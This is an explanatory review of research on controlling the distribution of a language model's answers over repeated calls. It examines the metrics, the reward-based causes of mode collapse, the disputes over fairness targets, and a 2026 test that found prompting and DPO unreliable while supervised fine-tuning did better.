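# Whether prompt engineering and Direct Preference Optimization can control a language model's output distribution over repeated samples

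## What does it mean to control the output distribution of a language model?

A large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, writes by repeatedly computing probabilities for the next piece of text and drawing one piece at random, so the same prompt usually produces different text each time. People who collect many answers often care more about how often each kind of answer appears than about any single answer. *Controlling Distributional Bias in Multi-Round LLM Generation via KL-Optimized Fine-Tuning* (Jiang, Keleg and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of sending the prompt "Write a story about a nurse in the UK!" 100 times and counting how many of the nurses are women. The count might be near 50, near the percentage of women among real British nurses, or 100.

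The attribute is the feature of the output that one counts, here the nurse's gender. The output distribution is the probability of each kind of answer when the same request is sent to the model repeatedly in separate calls. Controlling it means making those probabilities match a target distribution chosen beforehand. Jiang and colleagues tried two standard tools for steering a model, prompt instructions and a training method called Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), and report that neither controls the distribution reliably. How widely this finding applies depends a good deal on what one measures and which target one compares it with.

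### From prompt to answer

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. The network computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by raising the constant e to each score and dividing each result by their sum. *Large Language Models*, a textbook chapter (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), gives an example with a four-word vocabulary. After the text "So long and thanks for", the words "all", "the", "your" and "that" have scores of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5, which become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. The program draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and computes new scores for the next token. It repeats this until it draws a token that marks the end.

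Whoever runs the model can change these probabilities by setting the temperature, a number that divides every score before the softmax. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.59, and lowering it to 0.1 raises that probability to 0.95. A temperature of 10 makes the four words almost equally likely, with probabilities between 0.23 and 0.27. At a temperature of 1, the draws follow the model's own probabilities. Jiang and colleagues ran their main tests at this setting.

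Temperature gives only limited control over the output distribution, because dividing all the tokens' scores by the same positive number never changes their order. If a model gives "woman" 0.9 and "man" 0.1, raising the temperature moves the split towards 50/50 and lowering it moves the split towards 100/0, but no temperature produces 30/70. Raising the temperature also makes every other token in the vocabulary more likely, including ones that make no sense in that place.

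Sometimes the right temperature exists but is far higher than the interface allows. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4o for one draw at a time from stated distributions and found that its top two scores could differ by 14 or more. At temperature 1, a gap of 14 gives odds of about 1.2 million to one. A 70/30 split requires a gap of ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, so the temperature would have to be near 17. The public interface allows a maximum of 2, at which the less likely answer would still appear only about once in 1,100 calls.

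The gender of a nurse in a story is not a token, though. A whole story has a probability too, the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and the probability of an attribute value is the sum over all the stories that show it. Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, write this as

π(x) = Σ P(y), summed over all responses y with φ(y) = x,

where P(y) is the probability of the response y and φ is the parser, the rule that reads the outcome off a response. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the story opens with "Sarah" half of the time, "Emma" with probability 0.2, "James" with 0.1 and "The nurse" with 0.2, and that after "The nurse" the text turns out to be about a woman nine times in ten. Then the probability of a woman is 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.88. No single token carries that 0.88. A direct question such as "What is the gender of the nurse?" packs the whole decision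 into a token or two, whereas a story scatters it over names, pronouns and descriptions, and anyone who wants to shift the total has to shift many of these at once.

The parser may also distort the measured distribution. For example, a story narrated in the first person by a nurse may never reveal the nurse's gender, so evaluators have to decide how to handle it. Arabi and colleagues exclude unreadable responses from the distribution and report their rate separately. Jiang and colleagues use a second language model to classify stories, so that model's mistakes affect the count.

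Calls also have to be independent, meaning that no call has access to the answers from the others. Renda, Hopkins and Carbin (2023) distinguished repeated single draws from a list of draws in one response in *Can LLMs Generate Random Numbers?*, an early study of the problem. In a list, the model computes each item from text that includes the earlier ones, so a run of heads can raise the chance of tails. Separate calls can't correct for earlier results in this way. Zhao, Du and Wang (2026) therefore treat them as draws from one fixed distribution in *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*. They split the expected error into a constant mismatch with the target and noise that shrinks with the square root of the number of calls. Making more calls gives a more precise estimate of the mismatch but does not reduce it.

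### Two ways to move the probabilities

Developers build a language model in stages. The first produces a base model, which has learned only to predict text, so it may continue a request instead of answering it. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Post-training*, give an early example in which a model asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old responded with "Explain the theory of gravity to a 6 year old," as if the requests were items on a worksheet.

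Supervised fine-tuning continues the same next-token training on example requests paired with good answers, which raises the probability of those answers. Preference training usually follows. The result is an instruction-tuned model, the kind most people use.

DPO is a form of preference training that uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, with one marked as better. Training raises the better answer's probability relative to the worse one's. A setting called beta controls how strongly the model is kept close to the reference model, a frozen copy of the model from before training. A smaller beta allows larger changes. No single pair specifies a frequency, so someone who wants women in 60% of the stories can express that target only through how many pairs have the story with a woman marked as better. Whether training then produces 60% depends on the mathematics of DPO.

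Prompting changes the model's input but not its weights. An instruction such as "make 60% of the nurses women" becomes part of the text from which the model computes its scores, so it changes the probabilities for that call. It has to do this separately in each of the 100 calls, and each call produces a single nurse.

### Which frequencies, and for what

Jiang and colleagues define distribution bias as the difference between the observed distribution and the target. Whether a model is biased therefore depends on the target chosen, and the usual targets conflict with each other.

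The target distribution can match real-world shares. In the United States in 2024, for example, about 96% of workers in construction and extraction jobs were men. The target can also be equal shares, which a publisher of educational stories may well prefer, or any other numbers the user picks. Jiang and colleagues reasonably count equal shares as one case of a user's choice, but equal shares come up so often that they need their own name. The arithmetic is the same for all of these targets. However, a user can ask for real-world shares without stating them in the prompt, and then the model also has to supply the right figures.

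The choice of target distribution is partly ethical. Jiang and colleagues point out that real-world proportions are useful information in tasks such as medical diagnosis, but that reproducing them in stories about occupations can reinforce existing inequities. They leave the choice to the application, which seems unavoidable for a method that matches distributions.

Simulated surveys are probably the clearest example of a use that depends on how often a model gives each answer. A researcher gives the model a description of a person and a survey question, treats each call as one draw from that person's possible answers, and combines the answers into an estimate for a population. Jang and colleagues explain that this procedure assumes the answers vary across calls as such draws would. If the model returns the most likely answer every time, the spread of opinion disappears from the estimate.

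Zhao and colleagues look at two further uses. People who write multiple-choice tests want the correct answer to fall equally often on A, B, C and D, since otherwise test-takers can exploit the pattern. People who build synthetic data sets want the people in them to have a certain demographic make-up. In one example from the study, the model has to describe a person in a coat, as a prompt for an image generator. Gender and ethnicity have to follow US census figures (49.5% male, 20% Hispanic and so on), while coat colour has to be uniform over seven colours, so a single request can combine real-world and equal shares. Zhao and colleagues note that the common workaround is to have the model write code that calls an ordinary random-number generator.

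### Measuring the gap

Jiang and colleagues score each method by its mean absolute error (MAE). For every value of the attribute one takes the gap between the observed and the target share, ignores the sign, and averages. With k values,

MAE = (1/k) Σ |observed share − target share|.

Renda and colleagues, and later Jang and colleagues and Arabi and colleagues, use the total variation distance (TV) instead:

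TV = ½ Σ |observed share − target share|.

Total variation distance (TV) runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap, and it equals the fraction of outputs that would have to change to match the target. If 80 of 100 stories have a female nurse and 20 have a male nurse, and the target is 50/50, TV is ½(0.3 + 0.3) = 0.3, because 30 of the stories would have to change from a female nurse to a male one.

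Both formulas contain the same sum, so MAE = 2TV/k. The two measures are equal for an attribute with two values, but MAE is smaller when there are more. This matters for reading the results because Jiang and colleagues use two values for gender, three for sentiment and five for race. In total collapse, every output has the same value, so that value's share is 1 instead of the 1/k set by an equal target. TV is then 1 − 1/k and MAE is 2(k − 1)/k², the highest each can be against an equal target.

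| Attribute | Values | TV at total collapse | MAE at total collapse | Expected MAE of a perfect sampler, 100 draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.040 |
| Sentiment | 3 | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.038 |
| Race | 5 | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.032 |

An MAE of 0.32 is therefore the worst possible score for race, while for gender it corresponds to an 82/18 split, which is lopsided but still varied. Jiang and colleagues average their MAE scores over all three attributes. That average can still rank methods run on the same data, but its size doesn't mean much.

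The last column of the table is the noise floor, the error that remains even with a perfect sampler because the number of draws is finite. A fair coin tossed 100 times lands on exactly 50 heads about 8% of the time, and on average the count is about 4 away from 50. For a value with true share p, the expected gap between the observed share and p after n draws is roughly √(2p(1 − p)/(πn)), or 0.04 for p = 0.5 and n = 100. Averaging the scores of many occupations does not remove this error, since four too many and four too few both count as a miss of four. Only more draws lower the floor, and halving it takes four times as many.

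When real-world shares are skewed, a model can have a low MAE without varying its output at all. If it always gives a value whose target share is q, its TV is only 1 − q. Against the 96/4 split in American construction work, a model that always answered "male" would have an MAE of 0.04. A perfect sampler with a 50/50 target would have about the same expected MAE over 100 draws. Detecting a lack of variation therefore requires looking at the output shares themselves.

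Arabi and colleagues account for the noise floor by reporting excess TV. They simulate a perfect sampler with the same target and number of draws, and subtract its expected TV from the TV they measured. An excess TV of zero means that the model does as well as a perfect sampler, whatever the number of outcomes or draws, and a lucky run can score slightly below zero. The correction is reasonable near the target but subtracts a little too much far from it. For example, a model that always writes a woman has no sampling noise to remove. Its TV against a 50/50 target is exactly 0.50, but subtracting the floor for 100 draws lowers it to 0.46.

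## Why can every single output be fair while the distribution is not?

Many checks on language models judge one output at a time. A human rater, or a second model trained to predict raters' verdicts, reads a story and decides whether it is acceptable, for example whether it is well written and respectful of the people in it. Any mixture of acceptable stories therefore passes. If a story about a competent nurse called Sarah is acceptable, and so is one about a competent nurse called James, then 50 of each will pass, but so will 100 stories about Sarah, because no individual story is at fault.

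Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, call a requirement on every output "pointwise" and a requirement on the whole collection "distributional". In their example, all texts must be about sports (pointwise) and 50% of them must mention a female character (distributional). Both are requirements on an average. If each text scores 1 when it has the feature and 0 when it doesn't, the average must be 1.0 for sports and 0.5 for female characters. The average reaches 1.0 only if every text scores 1, so an editor can enforce the sports rule by throwing out each text that breaks it. The editor can't enforce the 50% rule this way, because a text is compatible with it whether or not it mentions a female character. A fixed yes-or-no rule for single texts can therefore guarantee a share of 0% or 100%, but no share in between.

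A distribution can also meet its target while individual outputs are unfair. If 50 of 100 stories are about women and all 50 make the woman look foolish, the TV from a 50/50 target is zero. *Laissez-Faire Harms* (Shieh, Vassel and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes omission (who fails to appear) from subordination (who appears in the lesser role). It reports both in 500,000 short texts that five models from 2023 wrote in response to prompts that left race and gender open. Half of the prompts call for a dominant character and a subordinate one, such as a doctor treating a patient. In stories like that, women could make up half of all characters while every doctor is a man. One could set a target for gender and role combined, but for plain insults it is simpler to keep a per-output rule alongside the frequency target.

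### Why no score for single stories picks out 60/40

Preference training often uses a numerical score, called a reward, in place of a yes or no. If r(y) is the score of output y and P(y) its probability, the average score over many calls is

J = Σ P(y) r(y).

Each probability is multiplied by a fixed number, so J is linear in the output distribution. In the nurse example, let stories about women score s_w on average and stories about men s_m, and let q be the share of women. Then

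J = q·s_w + (1 − q)·s_m = s_m + q(s_w − s_m).

This is a straight line when plotted against q, so it can't have a single peak at q = 0.6. If the line slopes, its highest point is at one end, where the nurses are all women or all men. If the two scores are equal, the line is flat and every split does equally well.

*Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward* (2026) proves in general that, for the choice of one token, some distribution that always picks the same top-scoring token attains the maximum. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, make the same point about whole texts. The best model under J puts all its probability on the top-scoring text or, if several tie, on those alone. They stress that a better scoring function doesn't help, because even if r captured human preferences perfectly, nobody would want a model that writes only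 the top-scoring text.

Khalifa and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to write text that a classifier would label "very positive". In one run, the score combined the classifier's label with the original model's probability for the text, so usually only one text could get the highest score. All 10,000 samples from the trained model passed the classifier, but they were all the same sentence: "Thank you for supporting the journalism that our community needs!"

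Ties matter more for fairness, though, because an impartial rater gives equally good stories about women and men the same score. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) analyzes the case where valid outputs score 1 and invalid outputs score 0. Every distribution over valid outputs then gets the maximum average score of 1, whether it repeats a single valid output or keeps all the variety the model had before. So a more even-handed rater does less to move a 90/10 model during training.

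It would be some comfort if a tie at least left the shares alone. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that it doesn't. In their idealised model of training, the probabilities of two outcomes i and j change according to

d/dt ln(p_i/p_j) = p_i·a_i − p_j·a_j,

where a is an outcome's reward minus the current average reward. They conclude that the more frequent outcome pulls ahead even when rewards are equal. That is a little too strong: if all outcomes have the same reward, every a is zero and nothing moves. The drift needs some worse outcome to be in play. Say that 50% of a model's outputs are good stories about women, 40% are good stories about men and 10% are gibberish, with rewards of 1, 1 and 0. The average reward is 0.9, so a is 0.1 for both kinds of good story. The two terms are then 0.05 and 0.04, and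 women gain on men for as long as the model still writes any gibberish. Since a language model in training always makes some mistakes, the qualification may not matter much in practice. In any case, nothing in the equation pushes the split back towards balance.

To single out one split, developers have to add something to the objective, usually a penalty for moving away from the original model. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures this change; it is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they separate. Dymetman proves that as the penalty's weight shrinks towards zero, the ideal result approaches the original model with its invalid outputs removed and the ratios among the valid ones unchanged. The penalty therefore breaks the tie in favour of the existing split. In his toy example, the original model gives three valid outputs probabilities of 0.10, 0.22 and 0.18, and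 invalid outputs the remaining 0.50. The ideal result gives the three valid outputs 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36. Similarly, a model that wrote nine acceptable stories about women for each one about a man would keep that ratio.

Even this holds only for the ideal optimum. When Khalifa and colleagues trained GPT-2 on the classifier's labels with a KL penalty, two sentences made up about 8,000 of the 10,000 samples.

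A bonus for entropy, or unpredictability, is another tie-breaker. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) shows that it gives a single optimal distribution, which is spread out. If the only possible answers are "woman" and "man", that distribution is 50/50. When the outputs are whole stories, the bonus spreads probability over texts, so the gender split depends on how many acceptable texts feature each gender.

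To reach 60/40, the objective has to include the target. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) gives a construction that keeps the KL penalty and sets each output's score by how far the original model's probability is below or above the target. With a penalty of weight β, the optimum multiplies the original probability of an output with score r by e^(r/β), then rescales the results to sum to 1. Getting from 90/10 to 60/40 takes a factor of 2/3 for women and 4 for men, so the scores are β·ln(2/3) and β·ln 4, or about −0.41β and 1.39β. Each story still gets its own score, but a story about a man scores higher only because the model writes too few stories about men, which a rater couldn't tell from reading the story.

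### Which outputs to count together

A distribution can also look right when it pools outputs that should be measured separately. If a model writes 50 stories about nurses, all women, and 50 about engineers, all men, the combined gender split is exactly 50/50. But within each occupation, the total variation distance (TV) from an equal split is 0.5, the maximum possible.

Jiang and colleagues avoid this by computing the error for each occupation before they average, but they still pool different wordings of the request. They test each occupation with 100 wordings, apparently with one answer to each. A model that always answered "female" to half of the wordings and "male" to the other half would get a perfect score against an equal target, although a user who sent any one wording a hundred times would see no variation. Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024), in *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*,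 give a real example of sensitivity to wording. ChatGPT responded to a request for project ideas with a mix of educational and engineering projects, and changing "5" to "some" in the request shifted that mix entirely.

Balance on individual attributes can similarly hide imbalance in their combinations. Fifty Black men and fifty white women are balanced by gender and by race, but include no Black women. There is no natural place to stop subdividing, and each subdivision leaves fewer outputs per group, which raises the noise floor. So whoever sets a target has to decide which groups it applies to.

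Tests that swap a name or a gender in the prompt measure a different property, which is whether the model's answers change with the swap. Eloundou and colleagues at OpenAI had ChatGPT models answer the same real requests for users with typically female and typically male names, then used a language model to judge whether each pair of answers showed a harmful stereotype. Because answers also vary by chance, they subtracted the rate of reversed stereotypes from the rate of ordinary ones. The net rate was below 0.1% over random English prompts, but above 2% for story writing with the older GPT-3.5 Turbo. Other tests specify the gender of the person the model writes about and compare, for example, how it portrays a female nurse and a male nurse.

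Both designs compare outputs with each other, and neither involves a target frequency. A model that always gives both Mary and John a female nurse passes the name-swap test. When the prompt already states the nurse's gender, the test can't measure how often the model would have chosen it. The reverse also happens. If a model matches the hero's gender to the user's, a pattern Eloundou and colleagues mention, the stories may be split 50/50 overall while Mary gets only female heroes and John only male ones. Anyone who wants both equal treatment and a given frequency has to run both tests. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak, 2026) ran both on the same models and got different results from the two.

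### Individual fairness and group fairness

Computer scientists met a related problem earlier, in decisions about people. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, define individual fairness as treating similar people similarly. A decision procedure M assigns to each person x a distribution over outcomes, M(x), and the condition is that

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

for every two people x and y. Here d is how much they differ in what matters for the task, and D is a distance between distributions, such as TV. Two equally creditworthy applicants must have the same odds of a loan, though one may get it and the other not. Statistical parity is a condition on groups: the people who receive an outcome must have the same demographic make-up as the population.

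Fairness in individual outputs and fairness in the distribution don't guarantee each other. In an example from Dwork and colleagues, a minority is 10% of the population, and an advertiser shows a good loan offer to people with high credit scores and a worse one to people with low scores. In a population of 100, the low-score group has nine of the ten minority members and nine of the other 90 people. Everyone gets the same offer as people with similar scores, so the procedure is individually fair, yet the good offer reaches 10% of the minority and 90% of everyone else. They also describe the opposite failure, in which a firm interviews enough minority candidates to pass an audit but takes little care to invite the best ones. The 50 stories that make women look foolish have the same problem, since the count is right but the treatment is bad.

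The analogy with stories is limited because Dwork and colleagues are concerned with real people who receive decisions, and a fictional nurse receives none. If we treat the users as the people, a model that writes a female nurse for everyone is individually fair, because all users face identical odds. *On the (In)Compatibility between Group Fairness and Individual Fairness* (2024) points out that a constant prediction trivially satisfies statistical parity, so the model also meets that definition among users. A collapsed model can therefore meet both classic definitions while failing a target for the content. Somebody has to choose that target separately.

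Dwork and Ilvento (2018), in *Fairness Under Composition*, add that systems that are each fair on their own can produce unfair results together. Suppose two advertisers, one for jobs and one for household goods, compete for a single slot on a web page, and the household advertiser wins whenever both bid. Two people are equally qualified for the job, so the job advertiser bids on each with the same probability, say 0.5. The household advertiser bids on the first person with probability 0.8 and on the second with probability 0.2, which is fair if their shopping interests differ that much. The first person then sees the job advertisement with probability 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, and the second with probability 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. The second person is four times as likely to see it, even though the two are equally qualified and each advertiser bids fairly.

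Something similar can happen when a language model is part of a larger product. If the model writes equal numbers of stories about women and men, but a quality filter lets through 90% of the stories about women and 60% of those about men, then 60% of the stories readers see are about women. Developers therefore need to measure the distribution of the outputs people see.

### The dispute over targets

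Jiang and colleagues take their definition of bias from *LLM Bias Detection and Mitigation through the Lens of Desired Distributions* (Shrestha and Srinivasan, 2025). Shrestha and Srinivasan trace the disagreement over whether the target should be the real-world distribution or an equal one to two disciplines. They write that computer scientists usually count any difference between the genders as bias, even one that exists in the world, while psychologists regard a model that reproduces the real difference as accurate.

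Among American dental assistants, 92% are women. If a model writes 92% of its dental assistants as women, its TV distance is zero from the real shares and 0.42 from equal shares. If it writes 50% as women, those distances are swapped. At any share between the two, the distances add up to 0.42, so a developer who moves the model closer to one target moves it equally far from the other.

The choice of measure can also change whether a model appears biased. Shrestha and Srinivasan found that the Llama and Qwen models they tested were unbiased when compared with equal shares but clearly biased when compared with real shares. Jiang and colleagues tested models from the same two families and found them closer to real shares than to equal ones. The results probably differ because Jiang and colleagues counted generated answers, whereas Shrestha and Srinivasan compared the models' loss (a measure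 of how improbable a text is) on sentences that differed in a gendered word. If that loss is averaged over tokens, as is usual, the difference looks smaller. In an eight-token sentence where only the gendered word matters, odds of nine to one shrink to about 57 to 43. Counting outputs is a better way to estimate what users will read.

Shrestha and Srinivasan argue for real shares on the grounds that a model out of line with reality is likely to mislead people. The argument against is that real shares partly result from past exclusion. Dwork and colleagues describe one rationale for affirmative action, that current measures of merit miss potential left undeveloped by unequal access to resources. By that reasoning, the 92% partly reflects who had which opportunities, and a model that reproduces it in its stories helps to perpetuate it. Equal shares avoid this but misrepresent the actual workforce.

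The argument from accuracy seems strong when people will treat the outputs as data, as in a simulated survey. It seems weak for fiction, because a story about a male dental assistant doesn't imply anything about how many men do that job. Many cases fall between these two, such as career advice illustrated with invented people.

### The user who sees only one story

Some users collect hundreds of outputs to build data sets or simulate surveys, but most ask once and get one story. That story could have come from a 50/50 model or a 100/0 one.

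Eloundou and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions from one or two responses. But ChatGPT already had hundreds of millions of users when they wrote, and they worry that subtle biases could reinforce stereotypes in aggregate without any single user noticing. None of the work cited here shows how large that effect is, and Eloundou and colleagues say they cannot determine the real-world effects of the differences between responses. Shieh and colleagues cite psychology experiments in which words associated with a race or gender activated stereotypes in readers, but those readers saw word lists, so the harm from generated stories is an inference.

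Another reply doesn't depend on adding up small effects. Individual fairness, as Dwork and colleagues define it, concerns the odds a person faces before the draw. A raffle that leaves out half the tickets is unfair to the people holding those tickets, even though each person sees only one draw. A man training to be a nurse who asks a collapsed model for a story about his profession is in a similar position, because he had no chance of getting a story about a man.

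The objection is strongest when a task has one right answer. Korbak and colleagues grant that in translation or summarisation a user may want only the best output. They still consider the full distribution useful, because its spread indicates how uncertain the model is.

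## What did the direct test of prompting and DPO find?

Jiang and colleagues released the most direct test of prompting and DPO in April 2026 and published it that July in the proceedings of ACL, a leading computational linguistics conference. They gave both methods and supervised fine-tuning the same targets and counted the answers. Writing the target into the prompt raised the average error in all four models. DPO got the worst possible score whenever the target was equal numbers of men and women. Supervised fine-tuning did much better on the same target frequencies. The results for individual attributes are more mixed than the averages, and some of the apparent improvements are small.

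### Models, questions and targets

The four models are Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-1.5B from Alibaba, and Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.2-1B from Meta. All four are instruction-tuned, free to download, and date from 2024. The last number in each name is the approximate number of parameters, the network's adjustable values, in billions. These models are far smaller than those behind current commercial chatbots, so their failures don't show that larger models would fail too.

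Jiang and colleagues used six data sets, drawn from 25 occupations for the UK and 14 for the US. Four covered gender, with two targets for each country, the real share of women and men in each occupation and an equal split. The other two covered race (five categories, as in American official statistics) and sentiment (positive, negative or neutral), using only the US occupations and equal shares.

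The basic question about gender was "What is the gender of the [occupation]?" The other two asked about the worker's racial background and how the model would describe the worker's mood. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 rephrased each question into 100 wordings per occupation for training and 100 for testing. With one answer per test wording, a UK data set has 2,500 answers and a US one has 1,400. Jiang and colleagues sampled at temperature 1 and didn't cut off unlikely tokens.

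The question "What is the gender of the carpenter?" presupposes a particular carpenter, so a sensible reply would be that nobody has said which one. Jiang and colleagues don't report how many answers named no gender, or how they counted such answers.

The gender also seems to have often come late in the answer. Jiang and colleagues measured the probabilities of "Male" and "Female" at the first step of each answer, and they call the results consistent with the sampled answers. That is hard to accept for Qwen2.5-7B and the UK occupations, where the first-step probabilities had an MAE of 0.11 from equal shares and 0.25 from real ones, while the sampled answers had MAEs of 0.31 and 0.13. If the first word had determined the gender, the two sets of errors would be roughly the same.

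Using 100 wordings instead of repeating one prompt probably matters less. In an experiment in *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), 42 models each gave 20 answers to each of 30 prompts and to each of four paraphrases of every prompt. The average similarity was 0.821 among answers to the same prompt and 0.781 between answers to a prompt and answers to its paraphrases. Pooling different wordings therefore adds a little variety, which makes the test slightly lenient.

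### Writing the target into the prompt

Jiang and colleagues tried two kinds of instruction. The explicit instruction stated the target, for example "Generate responses such that 90% are Male". The implicit instruction told the model to follow real-world statistics but didn't provide them, so they used it only when the target matched the real-world proportions. They compared both with a baseline in which the unmodified model got only the question.

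The table shows their MAE scores for each data set, averaged over the four models. The last column shows the score for total collapse, which varies by occupation when the target is real shares.

| Data set | Unmodified | Explicit prompt | DPO | Supervised fine-tuning | Total collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, UK, real shares | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.13 | varies |
| Gender, US, real shares | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.20 | varies |
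| Gender, UK, equal shares | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.07 | 0.50 |
| Gender, US, equal shares | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.07 | 0.50 |
| Race, equal shares | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.32 |
| Sentiment, equal shares | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.44 |

Averaged over the six data sets instead, the explicit prompt raised the MAE from 0.267 to 0.311 in Qwen2.5-7B, from 0.238 to 0.247 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, from 0.222 to 0.250 in Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.280 to 0.319 in Llama-3.2-1B. But it lowered the error in 9 of the 24 combinations of model and data set, and much of the average increase comes from the sentiment data. Without sentiment, the explicit prompt lowers the average MAE in two of the four models, from 0.228 to 0.208 in Qwen2.5-1.5B and from 0.234 to 0.213 in Llama-3.1-8B.

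The instruction failed badly on sentiment. Jiang and colleagues asked for a third of the answers to be positive, a third negative and a third neutral, but three models each expressed the same sentiment almost every time. They scored 0.444, 0.443 and 0.435, where 0.444 is the worst possible score. Llama-3.1-8B had scored 0.159 before it was told the target.

The explicit prompt's best result was on equal gender shares in the same model. The MAE fell from 0.342 to 0.203 for the UK occupations, which is like going from an 84/16 split to a 70/30 one. This is a real improvement, though still far from 50/50. The US occupations show a similar improvement.

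Race scores improved in every model, but the improvement means less than it suggests. Qwen2.5-7B went from 0.319, which means that one race got more than 99% of the answers, to 0.240, which most likely means that the answers covered only two of the five races. The score was 0.240 for all 14 occupations, to three decimal places, and two-race answers would produce that score. Each of the three missing races would fall short of its target by 0.2, and the other two together would exceed theirs by 0.6. The gaps add up to 1.2, and dividing by five gives 0.24, however the answers divide between the two races, as long as each gets at least 20%.

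The implicit instruction raised the error in all eight cases where Jiang and colleagues tried it. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, it doubled the error for the UK occupations, from 0.176 to 0.355. In Qwen2.5-7B, it raised the average error on the two data sets with real shares from 0.131 to 0.228. Jiang and colleagues list the unmodified model's average as 0.267, which makes the prompt appear to have helped, but that figure also includes other data sets.

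This is a narrow test of prompting because Jiang and colleagues didn't try giving the model anything to help it match a percentage across separate calls, such as a random number to act on.

### Training on preference pairs

To build the training data, Jiang and colleagues made 100 example answers per occupation in the target proportions. For a target of 99% men and 1% women, 99 answers said "male" and one said "female". They used each example as the preferred answer in a pair. The rejected answer gave one of the attribute's other values, which they picked at random with equal probability.

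Gender has only two values here, so a 99/1 target gives 99 pairs in which "male" is preferred and one in which "female" is. An equal target gives 50 pairs each way, so overall the pairs favour neither gender.

DPO nevertheless scored exactly 0.500 on equal gender shares in all four models and both countries, with a spread of 0.000 across occupations each time. One stray answer in one of the 25 UK occupations would have given a spread of about 0.002, so the result holds for all 15,600 answers. Jiang and colleagues take a score of 0.50 to mean that the model has converged on one value. We can't tell from the score which gender that was, or whether it was the same for every occupation.

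A score of exactly 0.500 could also arise if no answer named a gender and unreadable answers still counted towards the total, because both observed shares would then be zero and each would miss its target by 0.5. Fine-tuning can damage a model badly enough to cause this. Jiang and colleagues found that DPO left general abilities such as arithmetic intact, but they checked only models trained on the real UK shares. Collapse onto one gender still seems the more likely explanation, since the DPO models gave readable answers on the other data sets, and a count of unreadable answers would show whether it is correct.

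DPO failed again when Jiang and colleagues trained on the UK occupations and tested on the US ones, most of which were new to the model. It scored 0.500 on equal shares in all four models, as before.

Outside the equal gender data sets, DPO beat the unmodified model in only six of the 16 combinations of model and data set: race and sentiment in both Qwen models, and real gender shares in both countries in Llama-3.2-1B. The gain in Llama-3.2-1B was large, with error falling from 0.330 to 0.147 for the UK. DPO's average error across these 16 combinations was about the same as the unmodified model's in the two Qwen models (0.25 against 0.25, and 0.23 against 0.22), higher in Llama-3.1-8B (0.24 against 0.16) and lower in Llama-3.2-1B (0.21 against 0.27).

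A model can score well on matching real-world shares even when its outputs collapse. In an example from Jiang and colleagues, women were 0% of the software developers the DPO model generated and 8% of those the unmodified model generated, compared with 21% of actual American software developers.

Jiang and colleagues conclude that DPO forces a model to settle on a single best response. That fits the equal gender results but not the ones for race. A model that gave a single answer per occupation would score 0.32 on race, while the DPO models scored between 0.175 and 0.264. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the best of them, about 44% of the answers would have to change to make the five races equally common. That is a poor match, but the model still varied its answers. The pairs were as balanced for race as for gender, so whatever causes the collapse didn't affect both equally.

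The results also don't isolate the effect of DPO, because each model went through two rounds of supervised fine-tuning on the example answers before three rounds of DPO. In the gender test, five rounds of supervised fine-tuning alone brought the same models close to 50/50, so DPO probably started from a fairly balanced model and made it less balanced.

Jiang and colleagues report a beta of 0.1 for KTO, the DPO-related preference loss in their own method, but don't report one for the DPO baseline. They also don't say whether the baseline's answers kept the labels that their method puts before every answer. If the answers did keep them, the baseline could have collapsed in its choice of label, which is a single token.

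Jiang and colleagues also do not report trying other settings. In the paper's checklist, they answered yes to a question about hyperparameter search (trying out several training settings) and best-found values, but the section they point to lists only one set of values. Other researchers train quite differently. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026), which used DPO to reduce gender bias, reports a beta of 0.1, one round of training and a learning rate (which sets the size of each training step) of 5 × 10⁻⁵, 50 times that of Jiang and colleagues. The results from Jiang and colleagues therefore show what one DPO recipe does, but not whether a larger beta or fewer rounds would have prevented the collapse.

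The confidence intervals don't help with this, because Jiang and colleagues computed them by resampling the test answers, not by training each model several times. The interval for DPO on race in Llama-3.1-8B must also contain a mistake, because it runs from 0.26 to 0.29 and the MAE of 0.227 is outside it.

### Supervised fine-tuning on the same frequencies

The supervised baseline was trained on only the better answer from each of the same pairs. Its average error was 0.135 in Qwen2.5-7B, 0.102 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, 0.131 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.142 in Llama-3.2-1B, roughly half that of the unmodified models. It had a lower error than the unmodified model in 20 of the 24 combinations. The method that Jiang and colleagues propose, which trains the model to draw a label for the attribute first and then answer accordingly, had even lower average errors, between 0.082 and 0.116.

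Supervised fine-tuning worked best on equal gender shares, where DPO collapsed. Its errors there ranged from 0.049 to 0.086, not far above the noise floor of about 0.04. This is probably the most useful comparison in the test. The models learned a near-equal split from a few thousand short examples, so neither their size nor the oddness of the question can explain DPO's failure.

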